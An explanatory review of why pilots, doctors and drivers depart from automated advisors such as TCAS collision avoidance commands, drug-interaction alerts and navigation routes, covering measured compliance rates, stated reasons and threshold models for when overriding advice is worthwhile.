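# Why people depart from the recommendations of automated advisors, and what follows when they do

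## Automated advisors and the ways people depart from them

An automated advisor is a system that recommends an action to a person who remains free to do something else. Examples include cockpit computers that issue climb instructions to pilots, prescribing software that alerts doctors to drug interactions, and phones that give drivers directions. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and acts, such as a pilot, clinician, driver, judge or manager. A deviation is any departure of the operator's action from the recommended one, intended or not, and an override is a deliberate deviation. Designers leave a person in charge so that bad advice can be corrected, but an operator who departs from good advice loses its benefit.

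An automated advisor differs from a system that acts alone because a person can do something other than what it recommends. For example, a car that beeps when the vehicle ahead slows down leaves the braking to the driver, unlike a car that brakes by itself.

### Three advisors

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, is a last barrier against mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Airliners worldwide have had to carry such equipment since the early 2000s, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and gets their distance, altitude and rough bearing from the replies. It then divides distance by closing speed to get the time until the closest approach, which is 30 seconds for two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots.

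The first alert, a voice announcing "Traffic, traffic", typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. It only prepares the crew, who must not manoeuvre in response to it. The second, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, is the resolution advisory (RA), a command to climb, descend or otherwise change or hold vertical speed. When both aircraft receive commands, their TCAS units exchange messages so that one command is upward and the other downward. Pilots have five seconds to begin responding, and two and a half if TCAS later strengthens or reverses the command. TCAS receives no information from air traffic control or the aircraft's own flight plan, and it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

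When a doctor enters or signs an order, the prescribing software checks the new drug against the others on the patient's list, using a table of known interactions. If it finds a match, it interrupts the doctor with a drug-interaction alert that names the pair, describes the possible harm and often recommends a substitute or extra monitoring. The doctor can cancel the order, stop the other drug, or dismiss the alert and continue. The alert has no time limit, though the doctor may have other patients waiting. The table describes drugs in general, and the doctor may know that this patient has taken both for years without trouble. Relevant facts like this, which the operator has and the advisor does not, are called private information.

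Route guidance software uses a satellite position, a digital map and estimates of traffic speed to compute the route with the shortest expected time. A driver can compare routes at leisure before setting off, but has about 14 seconds to act when told at 50 kilometres an hour to turn in 200 metres. If the driver misses the turn, the software computes a new route from the car's current position. Departing from the route is therefore much less serious than departing from a TCAS instruction. It is also hard to interpret, because the driver may have known a better route or may just have been in the wrong lane.

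Systems of the same type can differ in whether they only advise or also act. Airbus offers a mode in which the autopilot flies the TCAS command, and EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of A330s and of A320-family aircraft had it enabled in September 2021. The crew must still watch the manoeuvre and take over if the autopilot does not hold the commanded vertical speed. But a pilot who could otherwise depart from the advice by doing nothing has to intervene to do so when the mode is enabled. Some hospital software refuses to accept the most dangerous drug pairs, which is a prohibition rather than advice because the user cannot override it.

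Pilots may deviate from TCAS commands, but they are responsible for what they do. ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, notes in a letter that the rules of the air leave the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action will "best avert a collision", including manoeuvres based on TCAS commands. In practice, the procedures narrow the pilot's freedom considerably. Pilots are to follow a resolution advisory, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, though warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take precedence.

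### Forms of deviation

Explicit overrides are the easiest deviations to count because the software records them, often with a reason. The reason a doctor records depends partly on the options the software offers. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons on offer across ten US clinical sites, with individual sites offering between 3 and 100. Many sites listed reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

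Ignoring advice leaves less evidence of the reason than acting against it does. If an aircraft continues exactly as before after an automated command, its flight data look the same whether the pilot judged the command mistaken or never registered it.

Among automated advisors, TCAS has the most detailed classification of operators' responses, since flight data show vertical speed throughout the encounter. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), joint guidance from the airline trade association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sorts responses into followed, weak, not followed, opposite and excessive. A weak response goes in the right direction without enough speed or acceleration. An excessive response overshoots the command and counts as a deviation because it can injure people on board or create a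 conflict with a third aircraft.

How a response is classified depends on the method of assessment. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS commands a descent at 1,500. If the pilots use the full five seconds to react and then change vertical speed at the expected quarter of g, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet a minute eight seconds after the command, and it reaches the required descent rate after about twelve seconds. The guidance offers two methods. The stricter one compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one, and at eight seconds it would class these pilots as having done the opposite of what TCAS commanded. The other allows for reaction time and acceleration, and would class them as having followed the command.

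Some pilots do the opposite of what an anti-collision system commands. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was climbing towards 26,000 feet and responded to the command "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster. The command always meant a reduction, but it did not include the word "reduce". The FAA, the US aviation regulator, records in its booklet on TCAS that pilots occasionally made this mistake, and that the next version of the system replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". This error is a deviation but not an override, because the pilot may have believed they were following the command. It can also be worse than ignoring the command, because the other aircraft may be manoeuvring in a way that relies on this one complying.

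Partial adjustment falls between following a recommendation and rejecting it. For example, a doctor may prescribe the antibiotic ciprofloxacin to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, despite an alert about the interaction, but order an extra clotting test. A log that records only whether the order went through will show an override, even though the doctor took the warning seriously.

Where the advice is a number, researchers can measure partial adjustment with the weight of advice:

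weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 400 units, the forecasting software recommends planning for 500, and the manager settles on 425. The manager has moved 25 of the 100 units toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 25/100, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice in full. Values fall outside that range when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it, and the formula is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice. The measure also requires an estimate made before the advice arrives, which is much easier to get in a laboratory than in a cockpit. A group's mean of 0.5 can arise because everyone moves halfway to the advice, or because half the group adopts it and the other half ignores it.

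A low weight of advice is not necessarily a mistake. If the shop sells 440 units, the manager's figure of 425 is off by 15, while the software's figure of 500 is off by 60. But if the shop sells 500, the manager's figure is 75 too low.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

Judging a deviation therefore takes a second fact, whether the advice was right. Together the two give four cases.

| | Operator follows | Operator deviates |
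|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | The system helps | The operator loses the help; algorithm aversion does its harm here |
| **Advice wrong** | The error passes through; automation bias does its harm here | The operator stops the error; an appropriate override, if there were grounds for it |

Under the condition in the last cell, an override is appropriate only if what could be known at the time justified it, usually in the judgement of expert reviewers. It is not enough for the override to turn out to be right. EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can reliably tell during an encounter whether a TCAS command is unnecessary, and that only later analysis can settle the question. A pilot who ignores a command that turns out to have been unnecessary therefore falls in the bottom right-hand cell only by luck.

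A deviation rate adds up the two cells in the right-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish overriding correct advice from overriding wrong advice. For example, two clinics might each have 100 drug alerts, of which 20 are correct and 80 are false alarms, issued when no action was needed. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 20% in both. Doctors in both clinics override 80 alerts. In the first, they override the 80 false alarms and heed the 20 correct alerts, so they are right all 100 times. In the second, they override all 20 correct alerts and 60 of the false alarms, so they are right 60 times. Doctors who overrode 80 alerts at random would be right 68 times on average.

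A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 80 times and easily beat the random readers, so simple counts of right decisions can also mislead. Heeding a false alarm may mean a patient gets a slightly less suitable drug, while dismissing a correct alert may lead to a haemorrhage. To judge whether people act well, one needs all four cells and some idea of how much harm each kind of error does.

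Algorithm aversion and automation bias are tendencies, and they do not correspond to cells of the table. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, or rejecting it after seeing the algorithm err. This distrust is harmful when the advice is right, but it sometimes protects an operator from bad advice. Automation bias means following automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. An operator who follows wrong advice with no such evidence available is harmed by the advisor's error but does not show the bias.

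In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants in a simulated flight-monitoring task knew that the automated aid could be wrong and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

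### Misuse, disuse and the meaning of silence

An older vocabulary, set out by Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, uses four terms to describe how people treat a system over time. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which they blame mainly on false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. An example would be a hospital that switched on every alert in a vendor's catalogue, regardless of how the volume affected its doctors.

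Misuse corresponds roughly to the bottom left-hand cell of the table and disuse to the top right, but disuse can also keep a case out of the table. IATA and EUROCONTROL found that a number of aircraft fly daily in core European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. Pilots on those flights receive no resolution advisories, so they have none to disobey. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" also imply that the operator is at fault, though "abuse" places the fault elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues cite a related objection from the psychologist Neville Moray, that talk of operator "complacency" blames the person when the fault often lies in the tool.

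All four cells of the table presuppose that the system has issued some advice. But warning systems are silent most of the time, and their silence implies that no action is needed. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reported an experiment that hinted at two separate kinds of trust, and Meyer set out the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting as advised when the system issues a warning, as when a doctor cancels an order because of an alert. Reliance is taking no precaution when the system is silent, as when a doctor does not look up a drug interaction because no alert appeared. Too much compliance produces errors of commission, such as cancelling a drug that the patient needed, and too much reliance produces errors of omission.

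In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they lower the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Missed dangers should instead reduce reliance, because they make silence a less dependable sign of safety. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this in 2012 with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, much as a screener searches an X-ray of luggage. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the 3 was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. As expected, making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. But, contrary to the theory, when only 75% of red cues were correct, the students did not rely on the green cues either, although 90% of those were correct.

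Each group had only about 15 students, so finding no effect on compliance is weak evidence that there is none. A green light is also not quite the same as silence. But the effect on reliance was clear, and it suggests that false alarms damage more than just the response to alarms. In every group, the students told targets from non-targets less well than the cues alone would have, so their own judgement did not make up for the advice they discounted.

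## How often people deviate and the reasons they give

Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow TCAS commands range from 1% to 62%, and much of that spread comes from how people counted. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) collects the older figures. An IATA analysis of European data gave 1% and its global studies about 4%, but these relied on keyword searches of databases, not reviews of individual events. Data from 2011 gave 35% for aircraft en route, made up of 21% in which the vertical speed was wrong, 11% in which the pilots did not react, and 3% in which they went the opposite way. Fortune (2015) reported on another EUROCONTROL study, of more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action.

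### A year of radar recordings

The highest figure comes from radar recordings. An aircraft's transponder transmits its resolution advisories to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can count responses without relying on pilots' reports. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of these recordings for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours in the crowded airspace over western and central Europe. They left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, which may end before a pilot can respond, and kept 1,176 first advisories. Of these, 144 only told the pilot to stay out of a certain range of vertical speeds. They could not score these because the transponder message does not include the range, so the percentages are based on the other 1,032.

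Michalski and Drozdowski first scored pilots' responses eight seconds after each command, using the stricter of the two methods described earlier. By that standard, pilots followed 38% of commands, responded too weakly to 24%, flew the opposite way on 34% and overshot 5%. The international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA) repeated the 38% and 34% figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming.

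Some experts doubted that a pilot could always respond so fast, so Michalski and Drozdowski added the method that adjusts the target for reaction time and acceleration. It also allows 300 feet a minute for errors in the radar data. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when TCAS commands it to level off, and the pilot takes the full five seconds to react, then after eight seconds the pilot has had three seconds to slow the climb. The aircraft is still climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute. Adjusted scoring counts the command as followed because the climb has dropped below about 1,350 feet a minute, while strict scoring counts it as not followed because the aircraft should be level.

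The two methods also define "opposite" differently. Under adjusted scoring, a response is opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction by more than 300 feet a minute since the command.

| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Adjusted, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Adjusted, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
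| No response | no such category | 9% | no such category | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Commands scored | 1,032 | 894 | 875 | 803 |

The adjusted figures at eight seconds cover fewer level-off commands than the strict ones, but this does not explain the gap. In a fuller breakdown of 1,029 commands in the same study, pilots also followed 55% and did the opposite of 1%.

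Level-off commands account for nearly all the difference between strict and adjusted scoring in the number of opposite responses. Strict scoring counted opposite responses to 315 of the 759 level-off commands, and adjusted scoring counted one. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a magazine article about the strict results, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) wrote that in these cases the vertical rate "was increased rather than reduced". The adjusted scores show that this was mostly wrong, because they record no response, or a response in the wrong direction, to only 32 of the 759 commands. In at least 283 of the 315 cases, therefore, the pilots had begun to level off but had not finished.

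By 12 seconds the two methods give the same count of commands followed, since seven seconds of acceleration is enough to reach the required speed from almost any starting point. Their counts of opposite responses still differ, because an aircraft that levels off too slowly keeps climbing or descending for a while. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay levelling off until they reach an altitude that air traffic control uses.

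*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, suggests that recordings from the aircraft may be needed to settle which method is better. The adjusted method is better suited to counting deviations, because it is based on the standard response in ICAO's manual and does not count reaction time as disobedience. Even by this method, pilots fell short on 45% of commands, mostly by responding too weakly. The timing also favours the pilots. Radar picks up a command with a delay, so an interval measured as eight seconds can be up to eleven.

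Any deviation rate depends on when the operator's action is measured, whether it is compared with the full recommendation or with what the operator could have done by then, and the mix of advice given. Under adjusted scoring at eight seconds, pilots followed 63% of level-off commands but only 30% of commands to climb and 34% of commands to descend. Level-off commands made up about two-thirds of the total, so they raised the overall compliance rate. The same pilots would have a lower compliance rate in airspace where a larger share of TCAS commands were to climb or descend.

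Pilots complied least when they were flying level and TCAS told them to climb or descend. They followed 2 of 38 such commands, and the radar data show no response to 24 of them. By strict scoring, they also followed only 9 of 29 commands when TCAS issued a second command to climb or descend, often because the first manoeuvre was not working. Both samples are small, but these are the cases in which an aircraft most needs to change its path. Airline crews generally complied better than crews of business jets, cargo aircraft and military aircraft, while the type of aircraft made little difference.

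### What pilots report

Radar data don't show why a pilot did not follow a command, so EUROCONTROL ran a voluntary online survey of pilots with IATA's support. Of the 3,800 who replied, 1,387 had received at least one command (a resolution advisory) in the previous five years, and 1,321 of them said how many, for a total of at least 2,048. Of those 1,321 pilots, 194 (15%) remembered at least one command that they could not follow or did not follow precisely, but only 139 said how many times this had happened. EUROCONTROL assumed that the rest were similar and estimated 229 such commands, or 11% of the 2,048.

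The 15% and the 11% are easy to confuse. A poster with the same title as the study, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, gives 15% as the share of commands that pilots did not follow, but 15% is the share of pilots who remembered not following at least one.

The survey's estimate of 11% is far below the 45% of commands on which pilots fell short in a radar study. One likely reason is that pilots do not notice their own weak responses. A pilot who levels off a few seconds late probably remembers having obeyed. The radar figure drops to 10% if it includes only the cases in which adjusted scoring found no response or an opposite one. That is close to the survey's 11%, but partly by luck, because some pilots did notice that their response was too weak or too strong. When the survey asked pilots what they had done instead of following the command, 48% described such a response, 46% said they had not manoeuvred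 and 6% said they had gone the opposite way.

Of the pilots who had not followed a command, 131 gave a reason. The most common was visual contact with the other aircraft, with 59 answers (45%). Another 20 pilots (15%) said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 (11%) said they were too near the ground. Six did not trust the system, six were approaching parallel or closely spaced runways, five had contrary instructions from air traffic control, and four had heard on the radio that the other pilot was reacting.

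EUROCONTROL judged that 38% of these reasons might be legitimate. In 14% of the answers, pilots cited nearness to the ground, other cockpit alerts or the limits of the aircraft's performance, which EUROCONTROL placed under ICAO's exception for commands that would endanger the aircraft. Another 24% cited advisories that were too short, approaches to parallel runways or commands that pilots deemed false. These figures add up only if the pilots who deemed commands false are the six who said they did not trust TCAS. Counting distrust as a legitimate reason is odd, because EUROCONTROL itself holds that nobody can reliably tell during an encounter whether a command is needed. Without those six answers, the share of possibly legitimate reasons is 34%.

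Seeing the other aircraft is not on EUROCONTROL's list of legitimate reasons to deviate from a TCAS command. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one TCAS is reacting to, or the only one. Even a pilot watching the right aircraft can misjudge its height. In one incident described by EUROCONTROL, an Avro RJ100 airliner was approaching to land when TCAS commanded a climb because of a nearby ultralight. The pilot could see the ultralight, judged that it was already higher than the airliner, and descended to pass beneath it. In fact the ultralight was 200 feet lower. The two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

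The survey and radar findings on altitude seem to conflict. Of the commands that pilots remembered not following, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they remembered following. Most of the low-altitude cases involved visual contact. In the radar study, Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at every altitude and concluded that their data contradict the belief that it is mainly a low-altitude problem. But only 27 of the commands they scored came below about 3,000 feet, too few to conclude much about compliance there. Both findings could be true. Pilots may often disregard commands near the ground because they can see the other aircraft, and respond too weakly higher up for other reasons.

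### Prescribing alerts

Doctors override most of the alerts that prescribing software shows them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. These rates are shares of alerts, not of doctors or patients, so a doctor who dismisses the same alert at each of ten renewals adds ten overrides. The newest data in the review are from April 2017, so the rates don't cover later software.

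As with TCAS, an average can hide large differences between types of advice. The lowest average override rate cited here, 46.2%, comes from a study by Nanji and colleagues at a teaching hospital. Doctors there overrode 82% of allergy alerts, 68% of drug-interaction alerts and 52% of duplicate-drug alerts. The average is lower than all three because it includes other kinds of alert, such as suggestions to substitute a drug from the hospital's preferred list, and doctors must have overridden those less often. A hospital could therefore change its override rate just by changing which alerts it switches on.

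At the high end of the range, Straichman and colleagues found that doctors at an academic medical centre overrode 96.2% of alerts. The rate for major drug interactions was 96%, almost the same as for all interactions, so the label "major" seems to have made no difference. Override rates can differ by setting. Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in an emergency department but 57% on general wards.

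According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons for overriding alerts were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. For drug interactions, "will monitor as recommended" appears in nine of the studies and "patient has already tolerated this combination" in eight. Other doctors said that they had no reasonable alternative, that the benefit outweighed the risk, or that the alert was clinically irrelevant. Some blamed the data behind the alert, such as an out-of-date medication list or a recorded allergy that the patient does not have.

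These reasons make the override rate harder to interpret. A doctor who writes "monitor as recommended" or "adjust dose as recommended" agrees to follow part of the advice but is still counted as overriding it. If doctors keep these promises, the true rejection rate is lower than the override rate. The review doesn't show how much lower, because it lists which studies reported each reason, not how many overrides each reason accounts for.

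### Recommended routes

A driver can leave a recommended route and rejoin it a minute later, so researchers have to decide how much of a detour counts as non-compliance. In *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*, Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues (2017) marked the major decision points in the road network, where a driver has several routes to choose from. They classed a trip as fully compliant if the driver never left the recommended route, substantially compliant if the driver left it but the remaining decision points stayed the same, and non-compliant if the app had to work out a new set of decision points.

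The trial ran in 2015 with a phone app that nearly 20,000 people used at least once. Drivers followed the advice on about half of the trips that the researchers could evaluate if small detours are allowed, and on about a fifth if they are not. The researchers considered 50% compliance high compared with how drivers respond to route advice on electronic road signs.

Those percentages cover a small part of people's use of the app. On about 88% of trips, people used it only before setting off, and Wilmink and colleagues could not tell whether they then took the suggested route. Missing or confusing data ruled out many of the rest, which left almost 16,000 trips. The app also spread traffic across the network, so it sometimes recommended a route up to three minutes slower than the fastest. A driver who left such a route may have found the faster one. The researchers could not measure what drivers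 intended, and did not know whether the advice suited the trip, for example when someone had to pick up a passenger on the way. They used questionnaires to get some of this information.

They also describe an earlier field test by Arentze and colleagues, in which 100 truck drivers used a navigation system designed for trucks. The drivers left the recommended route 2.55 times a day on average, and gave travel time and route accessibility as their main reasons. This daily count cannot be compared with the Amsterdam percentages without knowing how many trips the drivers made.

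In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) studied far fewer people in much more detail. Seventeen drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, recorded their commutes and some trips to places they rarely or never visited. A dashboard camera filmed the road and the people in the car, and the drivers also recorded the navigation app's screen. Samson and Sumi then traced each trip on a map next to the app's first recommended route and interviewed the drivers about the differences.

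Drivers left the recommended route on 53 of 65 trips, or 82%. This is close to the strict figure from Amsterdam, although the sample is tiny and the drivers were recruited through word of mouth and social networks. On their daily commutes, the drivers mostly left the app running for the whole trip without following its route, so many of the deviations were not really rejections of advice. They were more likely to choose a recommended route when the trip was urgent, and many otherwise preferred roads they knew.

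Some of the drivers said they left a route because they did not know the roads the app had chosen or thought them unsuitable for driving. Others said that the app lacked local knowledge, or that its advice did not match their experience on the road.

The kind of junction may matter too. Samson and Sumi cite work by Fujino and colleagues, who analysed four years of satellite tracks from part of Kyoto and found significant deviations at junctions with poor road signs and near tourist areas. Drivers may have got lost or wanted to visit the sights. Fujino and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, and they did not know whether the drivers had been following the guidance at all.

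### What stated reasons can and cannot show

When software makes doctors choose a reason from a menu, the menu may not include the real one. The reasons that Poly and colleagues list for drug-interaction alerts do not include being in a hurry or not having read the alert. A doctor in that position has to pick a more respectable reason or choose "other", and in four of the studies some doctors chose "other" and typed nothing. Doctors also have to give a reason to get past the alert, so a busy doctor may pick whichever is quickest to select.

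Surveys depend on memory instead. The pilots were recalling events from up to five years earlier, and their memories do not match the radar recordings. Of the commands they remembered following, 34% were to climb and 28% were to level off or adjust vertical speed, compared with 13% and 65% in the radar study. The survey drew on pilots from 90 countries or more, so differences in traffic may explain part of this. But a sudden climb is also more memorable than levelling off a little early, so it is risky to rely on one of the survey's main conclusions, that the type of command makes no difference to whether pilots follow it, when the radar study found a large difference.

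Pilots may also remember their own conduct too favorably. Only 5 of the 131 reasons were a late or incorrect response, a wrong control input or a distraction, and only two pilots said they had failed to detect the command. Pilots who never noticed a command cannot report missing it, and those who responded weakly may believe they complied. The answers therefore describe mostly deliberate decisions, and a pilot can cite visual contact without embarrassment. EUROCONTROL noticed that first officers gave 47% of the reports about commands not followed, compared with 41% of the reports about commands followed, and suggested that junior pilots may be more willing to report what other crew members did. However, with 159 reports in the first group, the difference could be due to chance.

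Stated reasons are still useful because they show what people believed or were willing to say, and some of them can be checked. The RJ100 pilot's reason was presumably sincere, but the recorded altitudes show that it was mistaken. Samson and Sumi could compare what drivers told them with video of the road and recordings of the app. Hospital records can show whether a patient had taken two drugs together before, and whether the doctor who promised to monitor the patient ordered the test. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers compared overrides with patients' charts and clinical guidelines, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies.

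## When overriding the advice is the better choice

Expert reviewers judge an override afterwards, using the patient's chart or the flight data, but the operator has to decide without knowing whether the advice is correct. The operator therefore has to weigh the likelihood and harm of following wrong advice against those of rejecting correct advice.

### A threshold for a single alert

Let C be the cost of obeying a false alarm, such as a slightly less suitable drug, and let H be the harm of ignoring a correct alert, such as a haemorrhage. If p is the probability that the alert is correct, following it costs (1 − p)C on average and ignoring it costs pH. Following is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

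p > C / (C + H)

According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a very low threshold and a very high one. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

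Suppose that 1% of prescriptions are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 prescriptions, 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe, so the software flags 9 dangerous prescriptions and 99 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. Whether a doctor should follow them depends on the stakes:

| | H is 50 times C | H is 5 times C |
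|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2% | 17% |
| Cost of following all 108 alerts | 99C | 99C |
| Cost of ignoring all 108 alerts | 450C | 45C |
| Better choice | Follow | Ignore |

People can therefore be right to follow alerts that are wrong more than nine times in ten, even if they find them tiresome, and right to ignore alerts from software that detects nearly every danger. In the earlier example of two clinics, 20% of alerts were correct, so ignoring every alert is better than following every alert only if ignoring a correct one does less than four times as much harm as following a false one.

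### How strong the operator's own evidence must be

An operator usually knows something about the case besides the alert. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds that the alert is correct by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among correct alerts divided by how common it is among false ones.

In the example, the odds that an alert is correct are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. If H is 50 times C, the doctor should follow the alert unless the odds fall below 1 to 50. To justify an override, the evidence must therefore be at least 50/11, or about 4.5, times as common among false alarms as among correct alerts.

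Suppose the patient has already taken both drugs for years without trouble. If this is true of 50% of patients with false alarms and 10% of those with correct alerts, it is five times as common among the false alarms. The odds that the alert is correct fall to 1 to 55, a probability of 1.8%, and the doctor should override it. If it is true of 20% of patients with correct alerts instead of 10%, the probability falls only to about 3.5%, and the doctor should still follow the alert.

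When H is only 5 times C, the doctor should ignore the alert unless there is further evidence of danger. Unexplained bruising in a patient on a blood thinner would be enough if it were at least 2.2 times as common among correct alerts as among false ones.

Overriding an alert requires stronger evidence when the alerts are more reliable or the stakes are higher. If nine in ten alerts were correct, and ignoring a correct alert did 50 times as much harm as following a false one, the evidence would have to be 450 times as common among false alarms as among correct alerts. This supports the rule that pilots should follow the collision avoidance system TCAS even when they can see another aircraft, because a collision is catastrophic and a sighting is unreliable evidence.

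People do not revise their beliefs quite as Bayes' rule prescribes. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength moves a belief near 50% by more percentage points than a belief near 0% or 100%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. They may have taken the contradiction as a sign that they had misread the face. Across all 60,252 pairs of estimates, they moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation.

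### Where the threshold rule needs changing

The rule assumes that the operator must act on what is already known, as a pilot with five seconds to respond must. A doctor who can order a quick blood test has a third option, which may be better than following or overriding the alert.

The harms must also be independent of the probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that this condition fails when a treatment is meant to prevent the very event that defines the disease. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a blood thinner to prevent another. The drug can cause bleeding in anyone who takes it, including people who would otherwise have had a second clot, so its harm is not confined to those who did not need it.

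In such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend treatment when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad, and 5% for one who considers a bleed twice as bad. Many drug alerts warn of something that might happen to the patient, so this version often suits them better.

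### When a habit of overriding helps

The same reasoning applies to an operator's record over many decisions. Suppose that each decision has two options, one right and one wrong, and that the advisor recommends the right one with probability a. The operator overrides wrong advice with probability h and right advice with probability f. The operator then ends up with the right option in a share of cases equal to:

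joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The term a(1 − f) covers right advice that the operator follows, and (1 − a)h covers wrong advice that the operator overrides. An operator who always followed the advice would have an accuracy of a. Overriding therefore helps only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or:

h / f > a / (1 − a)

Suppose an advisor is right 85% of the time, and an operator overrides half of its wrong advice and 15% of its right advice. Out of 100 recommendations, the operator corrects 7.5 of the 15 wrong ones but wrongly overrides 12.75 of the 85 right ones. Joint accuracy is 79.75%, 5.25 percentage points lower than the advisor's alone. The operator has some ability to spot errors, since they override wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. But for overriding to improve accuracy, that ratio would have to be above about 5.7, because the advisor gives 85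 right recommendations for every 15 wrong ones.

The bar rises steeply as the advisor improves. The table shows what happens if the operator's habits stay the same:

| | Advisor right 85% of the time | Advisor right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio h/f needed | 5.7 | 19 |
| Joint accuracy if h = 0.5 and f = 0.15 | 79.75% | 83.25% |
| Loss compared with the advisor alone | 5.25 points | 11.75 points |
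| Highest f at which overriding breaks even, if h = 0.5 | 8.8% | 2.6% |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) states the condition more simply, as a requirement that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. This is the threshold rule for the case where following wrong advice is as bad as overriding correct advice. The threshold is then 50%, so the operator should override only when the advice is more likely to be wrong than right.

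An operator can override so often that no amount of skill makes up for it. An advisor that is right 90% of the time gives 10 wrong recommendations in 100, so an operator who overrides more than 20 of those 100 must override more right recommendations than wrong ones.

In a small sample, a person who overrides recommendations at random can still do better than the advisor by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an operator who receives ten recommendations, seven of them right, then follows seven chosen at random and overrides the other three. This operator has an 18.3% chance of doing better than the advisor.

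If an operator always follows their own judgement and is right with probability q, whether or not the advisor is right, then h equals q and f equals 1 − q. The condition reduces to q > a, so ignoring the advisor is the better choice only for an operator who is more accurate than it is. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Beyond AI advice* that operators who sometimes change their minds should be readier to accept an AI's advice the more accurate it is relative to them.

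### How often people clear the bar

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right. They disagreed with correct advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%, so per 100 cases they rejected correct advice about 14 times and wrong advice about 10 times. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

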